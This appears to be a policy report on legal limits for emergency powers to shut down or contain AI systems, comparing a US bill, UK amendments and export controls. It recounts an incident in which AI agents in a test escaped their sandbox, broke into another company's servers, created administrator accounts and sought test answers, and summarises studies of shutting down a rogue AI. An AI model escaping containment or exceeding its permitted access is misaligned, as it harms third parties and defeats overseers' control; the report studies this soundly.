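# Limits on emergency powers to contain AI systems: expiry, proportionality, reporting, review and compensation

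## What are AI containment powers, and why limit them?

AI containment powers are legal powers to slow, isolate, disconnect or shut down an AI system, or the computers and networks it runs on, to stop it doing harm. Each such action is a containment measure. Planners have in mind an emergency called loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it. Most of the writing on how to respond to loss of control dates from 2025 and 2026. Governments have hardly used such powers on AI yet, so much of what is known about limiting them comes from older emergencies such as epidemics, terrorism, wars and internet shutdowns.

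The nearest thing to a real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws in a sealed-off environment, or sandbox. On 8 July AI agents (models set up to act on their own over many steps) exploited a flaw in an internal software service, reached the public internet and looked for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents they were. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff realised the next day that the agents were OpenAI's. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that,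 according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), was the main driver. An earlier security alert, on 27 June, had led responders to a run of the same test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot".

Definitions differ on whether this was a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) includes any situation where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) limits the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July 2026 incident probably does not meet this stricter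 definition, since OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alarm.

### Who can contain what

OpenAI could end the incident because the agents ran on its own machines, which gives a developer finer control than anyone else has. A developer in that position can slow a model's output, switch off one capability, suspend some users, return to an earlier version or shut the model down. These are roughly the steps listed in the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that two representatives introduced that month. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had been using as a message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the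 main one. Even so, on 29 July staff found another saved version of the model in light use on the company's own systems.

Companies that host other people's systems know less about them but still have considerable power over them. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, disconnect a server from the network or shut down a whole hall of machines, usually without knowing what the customer's program is doing. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its side by fixing the vulnerability, revoking the stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines, without knowing which model was involved. But it could do nothing about the agents, which were still active inside OpenAI's network on 19 July.

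Network operators have blunter tools. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, describes three groups of these operators. Tier 1 providers own the internet's backbone and announce to other networks which addresses can be reached through them. If they withdraw those announcements, the addresses become unreachable. The second group is the twelve organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. The third group runs the more than 1,000 internet exchange points, the buildings where networks physically connect to one another.

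A government owns little of this equipment, so it acts mostly by giving orders to the owners, and its orders carry less weight abroad. Its advantage is that it can act on all the things an AI system needs. Gruetzemacher names five: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and autonomous robots. Isolating one data centre involves only a few companies. His most severe class of measures includes shutting down power and production, and at that level he expects catastrophic collateral damage, meaning losses to people and organisations not responsible for the threat.

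### Why planners want the powers agreed in advance

A pre-authorized power is one that a legislature grants before any emergency, with set conditions, so that officials can act without seeking new permission. The main argument for it is speed. In July 2026 the agents went from regaining internet access to administrator-level control of Hugging Face computing clusters in about four days, and few legislatures could even draft a bill in that time. Gruetzemacher thinks some incidents could happen too fast for people to decide how to respond. For accidental incidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers modeled on stock-market trading halts.

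Supporters quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* also point out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. In his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Lieu asked for "clear authority and process" for the federal government to shut them down.

The July 2026 incident is weaker support for this than it seems. OpenAI had the authority to stop the test on 27 June, and its staff chose to let it run. For most of the next three weeks, a government official with a shutdown order would not have known where to send it. Once the company understood what was happening, it acted without an order. The incident did not test the situations that would justify a pre-authorized power, in which a developer refuses to act, is unable to act, or does not control the machines the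 system has spread to.

Granting a power in advance also requires defining what triggers it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, offer a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the troubling behaviour appears only in research settings; at level 4, there are widespread incidents in everyday use and measurable harm; at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Such a scale is more useful for describing the overall situation than for deciding whether to switch off a particular system. A trigger set high enough to avoid false alarms may also come too late. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

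People who have rehearsed such a crisis wanted the plan written beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. The 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts, acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents under no one's control, spreading through systems worldwide.

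The players' response depended on who was to blame. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, and they could not do both. All four groups questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of machines connected to the physical world. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but there was none, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. They were also unsure how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and asked for estimates. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into large numbers of products. Some steps seemed sensible whoever was to blame, including hardening critical infrastructure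 and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

This was a two-hour game with a scenario chosen to be frightening, so it cannot show how a real cabinet would behave. It does show a gap that legislation alone would not fill. A statute can settle who may give the order, but the players were stuck on which machines the order should cover and what would break when those machines went offline.

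### What the extreme options would cost

Vermeer examined three measures at the extreme end of the range. He chose them because the United States might conceivably carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed an AI system that had spread around the globe, or soon would, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings weaken the pulse (a windowless one with metal siding cuts the field tenfold), so large computing facilities might suffer less damage than the power grid that everyone else relies on.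 The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states, unless those states had been warned and believed the warning.

The next option is to shut down the global internet, which could be attempted in three ways. Withdrawing the backbone routes would require simultaneous control of nearly all Tier 1 providers, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling the root servers would leave most lookups working for about a day, because many other computers keep copies of the root records, and a capable AI system could use numerical addresses instead of domain names. This method does look easier to carry out, since nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt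 most traffic but leave private lines and satellites working. All three methods would harm finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial control systems. A shutdown would also only hinder or contain the AI system, and people would then have to remove it from the world's computers without the internet to coordinate the work.

The last option is to release other software against the rogue system, either programs that multiply and use up the computing power it needs ("digital vermin") or programs that find and delete its copies. Vermeer rates these as relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. Tight human control may leave a program that deletes copies too weak to defeat the rogue system, but without that control the program could become a second emergency.

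Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI system that has already spread worldwide, so governments should plan with partners in advance and focus mainly on prevention. The paper, a preliminary study, deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing up a network or cutting power to a data centre. Where officials can identify the target, Vermeer expects options with less collateral damage to be better. His pessimism therefore applies to the most extreme measures. These still matter for the law because a power to take "any necessary measure" would include them.

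### The five limits

Pre-authorization removes a check, because officials don't have to persuade a legislature when an emergency occurs. Any restraint therefore has to be written into the power beforehand. Five limits familiar from other emergency law could provide it: expiry, proportionality, reporting, review and compensation.

Automatic expiry is meant to stop emergency powers and measures from outliving the emergency. It takes two forms, which people often confuse. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which addresses the risk that a government grows used to having the power. Order expiry ends one use of the power, such as a single shutdown order, but leaves the power in place. It addresses the risk that an order stays in force after officials have stopped attending to it. Under a statute with a five-year sunset and no time limit on orders,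 officials could keep a company's model switched off for years without having to justify it again. Under a permanent statute whose orders lapse after three days, the company could switch its model back on after that time unless officials made a fresh case, but the government would keep the power indefinitely.

Graduated response and proportionality are meant to prevent overreaction. A graduated response is a range of measures from mild to severe, each requiring stronger grounds than the one before. Proportionality is the legal requirement behind it: a measure must serve a legitimate aim, be able to achieve it, restrict no more than necessary and not do more harm than good. Vermeer's nuclear option has a clearly legitimate aim, but whether it would work is doubtful. A graduated response may also help prevent the opposite failure, in which officials do nothing because their only option is the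 most severe one. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know its harm will be manageable.

Mandatory reporting is meant to stop officials from using a containment power in secret, and companies from hiding the need for one. Companies report incidents to the government, which gives officials information to act on, and the government reports its use of the power to the legislature or the public, which restrains officials. Either requirement can have gaps. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules for companies may not cover the model that did most of the work in the July breach, which OpenAI kept for internal use.

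An after-action review examines what happened when officials used a power, whether the use was justified and what should change. Without one, the agency that gave the order is the only judge of it, and its mistakes are likely to recur. A review's independence depends on its terms of reference as well as on who conducts it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

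Compensation means paying bystanders for the losses an order causes them. If a government cuts the power to a data centre to stop one customer's AI system, every other customer in the building loses service too. Those customers might include a payroll firm or a hospital that runs its booking system there. They did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the outage, so leaving them with the loss is unfair. It also leads the official who signs the order to underestimate its cost. A government that knows it will have to pay has a reason to look for a narrower measure first.

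## What limits do current AI shutdown proposals contain?

The shutdown proposals of 2026 cover reporting better than the other four limits. None makes a shutdown order expire automatically, and only one, in two versions, mentions compensation. The most detailed texts are a bill in the US Congress and a clause that British backbenchers tried to add to a cyber-security bill. The British government rejected the clause but proposed its own security powers in the same bill. The US government had already made one company withdraw two AI models, using an export law that was not written for that purpose.

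### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI developers to keep the technical means to stop their most powerful systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use those means. As introduced, it applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The secretary would update both definitions by rule every year. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

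The secretary may give an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four things count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
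- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The conditions that trigger the power vary widely in severity. The second describes a disaster, but a coding agent that deleted an awkward log entry might meet the third. The secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but the bill sets no standard of proof. Because the trigger is so broad, most of the restraint has to come from the requirement that the action ordered be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

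That wording compares the order with the threat but leaves out the harm to people who rely on the system. When writing the standing rules for developers, the secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as throttling a system or going back to an earlier version. The emergency clause doesn't require the secretary to consider either. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the bill as establishing a graduated response, but the text only obliges the secretary to consider requiring one. An emergency order may still include milder steps, because its list of possible actions is open-ended, but the secretary doesn't have to try them first.

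The bill has no sunset clause, and orders under it have no end date. The appeal deadlines make this worse, because they can pass while an order is still in force. Suppose the secretary orders a model shut down on 1 March. The company has 48 hours, until 3 March, to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but only until 30 April, 60 days after the order. If the danger passes in May and the order is still in force, the company has no way under the bill to ask anyone to lift it. Expiry dates are meant for orders like this one, which was right at the start but has since become pointless.

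The first deadline is also tight for a company still working out what went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI found a stray copy of its model still in use ten days after its alarm went off. A company in that position would have to argue within 48 hours that the order was mistaken, or rely on the court. Treating the secretary's silence as refusal protects the company from stalling, but the bill sets no time limit for the court and does not say whether the model stays off while the judges decide. Only the company that received the order can challenge it by either route. Its customers get a notice, "to the extent practicable", telling them how the order might affect them.

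The secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions, after giving it notice and a chance of a hearing. That is about fifteen times what a company at the $500 million threshold earns from the technology in a day. Fines this large are probably needed for the power to work against the richest developers. But few companies would then risk ignoring an order they thought unlawful, so the quality of the appeal matters a great deal.

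The bill requires a developer to report a covered incident to the secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After giving an order, the secretary must send Congress a report naming the company, the actions ordered and the determination behind them, but the bill sets no deadline for this report. It need not include what the order cost, whether it worked or whether it is still in force. Nonpublic information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might learn little from either report.

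A fifteen-day reporting deadline is slow for containing an incident, though reasonable for learning from one. Had the rule been in force in July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to tell the government about agents it had identified as its own on 20 July. The secretary can give an order only after determining that an incident has happened, so in practice use of the emergency power would depend on companies reporting early or on the secretary learning of incidents from another source.

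The bill's audit is the closest it comes to an after-action review. Once a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the secretary must verify this through inspection or another forensic check. The audit could establish that the model was off, but it does not cover whether the shutdown was justified, and the department that gave the order conducts it. The bill does require the company to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its telemetry (the automatic records of what it did). An independent reviewer would need both, so adding a proper review later would not take much redrafting.

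Nothing in the bill provides for compensation, either for the developer or for anyone who depended on its system.

### Would the bill have covered the July incident?

The bill's drafters are very unlikely to have been thinking of the Hugging Face break-in, although Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to it. The text has a printing date of 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

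This may explain why an event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Developers would do less of this testing if the government were entitled to switch off a model whenever a test provoked bad behaviour. But the exclusion is awkward, because the July agents were taking part in a test when they got out of the sandbox.

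OpenAI could therefore have argued that the whole episode happened during structured testing and that the secretary had no power over it. The government would reply that the test was confined to the sandbox and the agents left it when they reached the public internet. The definition of red-teaming supports the government, since it requires a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. "Other structured testing" is undefined, which helps the company. The government's reading seems better, because otherwise the bill would exempt the escapes it is meant to address. Still, a power meant for the first hours of an emergency should not depend on winning that argument. Limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would settle the question.

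Even on the government's reading, the secretary would have faced a second difficulty. The break-in killed nobody, and there is no sign that it did $100 million of damage, so the secretary would probably have relied on the loss-of-control definition. That definition requires a goal the developer did not intend, and the drafters seem to have had AI systems with strange aims in mind. In this first big case, the agents were trying to do well on the test, as OpenAI had set them to do, but they used criminal means. The definition also mentions systems that get around safety restrictions without permission, and a court would probably accept that the July agents fit.

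Another gap, which the July incident doesn't expose, is that the bill's emergency power applies only to the company that operates the system and sells access to it. If a system copied itself onto other people's machines, the secretary could order its developer to shut it down, but the developer could not comply. The bill gives the secretary no comparable authority over the data centres or networks where the copies were running.

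### New clause 12 and its successor in the Lords

The main British proposal, Alex Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), starts with those data centres. Known as new clause 12, it was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Sobel is a Labour MP, and eleven other members signed it, including two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. In the Commons debate of 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), he argued that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. The Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords without his clause.

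The clause would have allowed ministers to create a shutdown power by regulations, and it listed some things those regulations had to contain. A minister could then direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre made available to many people or to essential services. The threshold would have been much higher than the American one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure in an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" covered large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or defence, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

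Above that threshold, shutdown is the only measure the clause would let a minister direct, and the word "proportionate" does not appear. The powers are called "last-resort" powers, but no provision requires the minister to try anything else first or to explain why nothing else would work. The high threshold protects against casual use, but once it is met, it does not help an official decide whether to shut down one rack of servers or the entire building.

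Reporting is the clause's best feature. Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister must lay a report before Parliament setting out the direction and the reasons for it, and must take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Opposition in the debate does not end the direction. The clause also requires a report every six months on the causes of AI emergencies, such as autonomous cyber-attacks and systems that escape human oversight, but these reports need not discuss how ministers have used their powers.

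The clause sets no expiry date for a shutdown. A data centre must stay off until its operator has completed a "post-mortem" process, which includes reporting the incident and putting measures in place to stop it happening again. This makes sense if the operator's poor security caused the emergency, but it is harder to defend if the operator merely rented machines to the customer whose AI system went wrong. The clause does not say who decides whether the post-mortem is good enough, or how quickly they must decide. The post-mortem covers only the operator, and nobody is required to examine the minister's decision.

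Unlike the American bill, the clause mentions compensation, but the right to it is oddly placed. It is attached to a separate set of enforcement powers, which let officials close premises or turn systems off themselves. Officials get those powers when they reasonably believe that someone has broken, or is about to break, the rules on preparing for a shutdown, such as the rule on installing the necessary equipment. After officials use these powers, operators and providers can apply to the High Court, which may confirm, change or cancel requirements and may order compensation.

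The clause would give an operator that obeys a direction fewer rights than one whose machines officials turn off themselves. Suppose two data centres receive the same direction, and the first obeys at once and loses a week of business. Under the clause, its operator has no right to apply to the High Court and no route to compensation. If officials suspect that the second never installed the shutdown equipment, and go in and turn the machines off, its operator must receive written reasons and can ask the court for relief, including money. The first operator could still seek judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a minister's decision in Britain, but that rarely leads to damages. The clause gives nothing to customers of either data centre. The drafters probably didn't intend this result, and ministers could have corrected it in the regulations, but nothing would have obliged them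 to.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the idea in the Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), was on the order paper by 26 August. It extends the duties from data centres to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, so a minister would no longer depend on the data centre's owner. It also adds penalties of up to two years in prison for operators or AI companies that fail to prepare. It keeps the seven-day report and the post-mortem, and still has no expiry.

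Adding the new penalties as subsection (6) also broke the right to go to court, because it pushed the later subsections down by one and nobody updated the references. The duty to tell operators about the High Court now applies when officials use "powers under subsection (6)", which contains only the prison terms. The court's power to grant relief refers to an application under a provision that now lists ways of switching systems off. As a result, the only compensation right in any of these texts did not work as written, although judges can correct obvious slips of this kind and the peers could have fixed it with a further amendment.

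The same list contains a milder proposal from Lord Clement-Jones with better safeguards. It would let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards for some of them and suspend or restrict any that fail. The institute would have to consider the desirability of proportionate regulation, and ministers would have to make rules on notice, representations and appeal. The power to shut down a data centre would carry no such right of appeal.

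### What the British government offered instead

In autumn 2026, ministers moved towards some kind of AI power but refused this one. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Peers were calling for a kill switch at about the same time. Kelly (2026) added the objection in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that British firms would also have to rely less on foreign technology.

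Within days the government rejected the kill switch. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere. This is a good argument against blocking access to a model that runs abroad. A British order could not have stopped the July agents, which were running on OpenAI's own machines. The argument is less convincing against the other half of the proposal, turning off data centres. If an AI system in a British data centre is attacking the British power grid, turning off that data centre removes one source of the attack even if copies exist in other countries.

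On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their products, and that the government would consider how the cyber-security bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to understand how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details to follow in secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an act). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises a new government clause from the same month for giving ministers very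 broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

These look like investigative powers, so they could be a basis for the after-action reviews that the other proposals lack. But most of the limits on them are left to secondary legislation, so members of Parliament would vote on the clause without seeing those limits.

The government's other amendments to the bill attracted less attention but may matter more for containment. They concern what ministers call vendor-related directions, and appear in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 4 September. A minister could order an organisation that provides an essential service, or a supplier to such an organisation, to stop using another company's products, or to remove, disable or modify them, where their use could threaten national security. The text does not mention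 AI, but it seems to allow a minister to tell a power company to disconnect a particular AI agent, wherever its developer is based. This avoids the government's own objection to the kill switch, because disconnecting the agent at the customer's end works even if the model stays available everywhere else.

These directions have a better proportionality test than the American bill. The minister must consider the direction necessary and its requirements proportionate to its aim. The minister must normally consult the organisation and the vendor beforehand and give reasons, with exceptions for national security. Afterwards the minister must publish a notice of each direction and give Parliament yearly totals, but may withhold details and order recipients to keep quiet. The amendments provide no compensation.

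The proposals include a time limit, in amendment 127, but it is weaker than it may seem because it applies only to regulations made in urgent cases. Before ministers can direct most kinds of organisation, they must name or describe those organisations in regulations that both Houses approve in advance. In an urgent case, amendment 127 lets a minister make the regulations first and get approval later. The regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within 28 days.

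Three details weaken this. The count leaves out any period when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when either House is adjourned for more than four days, so regulations made just before a six-week recess could last ten weeks without a vote. A minister may make new regulations after the old ones lapse, and the amendment does not require new facts. Most importantly, a lapse does not affect "the validity of anything previously done". A direction the minister gave before the lapse would apparently stay in force until someone revoked it, even though the list that made it possible had gone. The lapse would only stop the minister from using that list to direct more organisations.

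The bill provides for ministers to review, vary and revoke directions, and requires a report on how the legislation is working at least every five years. Lord Clement-Jones proposed shortening that to three years and Lord Arbuthnot to two. No version makes the powers depend on the report's conclusions. Lord Clement-Jones also proposed an appeal to a tribunal that would reconsider the merits, but only against penalties and findings that someone had broken a direction. As in new clause 12, a company would therefore have a better chance in court if it disobeyed the direction first. The government was still tabling amendments to the bill on 19 October.

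### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government acted without any of these limits while legislators were drafting them. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both were available again on 1 July, 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Congressman Ted Lieu's office attributes the order to the models' advanced hacking abilities and calls the use of an export law awkward.

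Export law was an awkward basis for the order because it regulates foreigners' access to technology. According to Westminster Brief, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, described the order to MPs four days later as a decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign may have to withdraw a model from everyone. That could explain why the withdrawal was total even though Onwurah mentioned only foreign nationals. Export law would do little to contain a dangerous system that only Americans use.

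Commerce's usual authority for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If the June order rested on it, Anthropic had few of the protections in the bills above. The act has no expiry date and does not require restrictions to end after a set time. Its opening statement of policy limits controls to what is necessary and calls for full consideration of their effect on the economy, but this is more guidance for officials than a test companies can enforce. Commerce reports to Congress once a year on export controls as a whole. The act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to ask federal courts to overturn an agency's action. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the statute, but those arguments are harder to win.

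The restriction ended in under three weeks, so a power without formal limits does not always produce a long shutdown. But Anthropic is a large company with the means to negotiate, and many users would notice the loss of its models, so a smaller developer might have waited longer.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not have replaced this route. Lieu's office offered the bill as a solution to both the June and July episodes, but its emergency power requires an incident that has already happened, and a model being very good at hacking does not count as one. The bill also does not say that its procedure is the only way to shut down a model. If it passed, officials worried about a model's abilities could still use export law, and officials who could use either might prefer export law because it allows no appeal and requires no report.

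Lawfare's analysis points to an even less formal kind of control. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare calls the combined result a licensing system in practice. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose two models has good reason to hold back a release when officials ask. Limits on formal orders, such as expiry, reporting, review and appeal, do not apply to such a request.

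### The texts compared

The table covers only what each text provides. Courts might add protections from general constitutional or human rights law.

| Power | Expiry | Proportionality | Reporting | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | None for the power or for orders | Order must be proportionate to the incident; milder steps optional | Company reports in 15 days; report to Congress has no deadline | Audit of compliance only; company may petition within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days | None |
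| New clause 12 (UK, Commons) | None; restart only after a post-mortem | High trigger, but shutdown is the only measure | Report to Parliament in 7 days, with a debate sought | Post-mortem on the operator; High Court for enforcement action, not for the direction | High Court may order it, for enforcement action only |
| Lord Clement-Jones's version (UK, Lords) | As new clause 12 | As new clause 12 | As new clause 12 | As new clause 12, with faulty references to the court's powers | As new clause 12, with the same fault |
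| Vendor-related directions (UK government) | Urgent regulations lapse after 28 days unless approved; directions continue | Must be necessary and proportionate | Public notice and yearly totals, with security exceptions | Ministers may review, vary or revoke | None |
| Export Control Reform Act (US law, probable basis of the June 2026 order) | None | Statement of policy only | Yearly report on all export controls | No ordinary court review; constitutional and "beyond the statute" claims remain | None |

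## How do graduated responses and proportionality tests work?

The American kill-switch bill and the British plan for vendor-related directions both use the word "proportionate". Its meaning is fairly settled in Britain, where judges apply a four-question test. American courts have no single general test of this kind, so they would have to work out what the word requires of a shutdown order. A graduated response applies the idea of proportionality before the emergency.

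### The four questions

The test comes from a 1986 Canadian case, *R v Oakes*, and British judges later adopted it. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) reproduces the version that Lord Reed, a Supreme Court judge, set out that year. In simpler words, a court asks:

1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Rational connection: does the measure help to achieve that objective?
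3. Necessity: could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Fair balance: does the harm to the people affected outweigh the measure's likely benefit?

Most measures pass the rational connection test. Necessity is harder to judge because someone can nearly always propose a milder option. Lord Reed quoted the American judge Harry Blackmun's remark that any judge with some imagination can think of something a little less drastic. A milder measure therefore counts against the government only if it would have worked about as well. Fair balance depends on how much the measure itself contributes to its aim, so even a very important aim does not justify a harsh order that barely advances it.

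The closest precedent for an order against one cloud company is probably the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury ordered the British financial sector to stop dealing with an Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The court struck the order down by five votes to four because comparable banks posed the same risk and the Treasury had not justified singling out this one. An order that stopped one cloud provider while its competitors went on hosting the same AI agent would be open to the same objection.

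The judges also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before the order took effect. They made an exception for cases where advance notice would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. Containing an AI agent that can read its host's email is a good example.

The four dissenters on the main point used the same test but reached the opposite answer, largely because they gave ministers more leeway. The UK Supreme Court took that approach in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), upholding a worldwide freeze on a businessman's assets under the sanctions against Russia. The majority said judges must decide proportionality for themselves, but it gave ministers a wide margin on national security and required only "some plausible contribution" to the aim. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought judges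 abdicate their responsibility if they defer to ministers on whether a measure strikes a fair balance. Ministers ordering an AI shutdown would probably get similar leeway, since they could cite both national security and technical uncertainty.

### Belmarsh: a real emergency and the wrong measure

Even in a grave emergency, a government's leeway has limits, as the Belmarsh case showed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament took two weeks to pass a law that let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism but could not deport them, for instance because they might be tortured at home. The government held 16 people under the law, some of them in Belmarsh prison in London. Such detention conflicted with the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights, so the government formally suspended that right. The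 Convention allows this only in an emergency threatening the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires.

The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in December 2004. The European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) quotes their judgment at length. Eight of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency. The government argued that ministers and Parliament should also decide how to respond to it, but seven judges rejected this and concluded that the detentions did not fit the threat:

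- The law ignored British suspects, although intelligence suggested that more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan.
- Detainees could go free by leaving the country, and two did, for Morocco and France. If they were as dangerous as the government believed, they could go on plotting there.
- The law was broad enough to cover supporters of groups that had nothing to do with the emergency.

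Lord Bingham also noted that the authorities were already using a milder measure. One detainee was on bail at home with an electronic tag, no computer or mobile phone, and a duty to ring a security company five times a day. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions would not work. The judges found the law discriminatory too, because British suspects who posed the same kind of threat stayed free.

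If courts treated AI containment the same way, they would rarely question an official's finding that a system was out of control, but they would look more closely at whether the order reached the system. An order that switched off a developer's public service but left copies running on rented servers would have the same flaw as the detention law, because it would burden one group heavily and leave much of the threat in place.

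The comparison is weaker in two respects. Belmarsh concerned years in prison, and judges protect liberty more strongly than business assets. The remedy was also slow. The detentions began in December 2001, and the Law Lords' declaration that the law breached human rights did not oblige the government to release anyone. Most of the detainees who had challenged the law stayed locked up until March 2005. A company or hospital cut off by a containment order cannot wait three years, so the order itself has to include most of the protections.

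### Building a ladder

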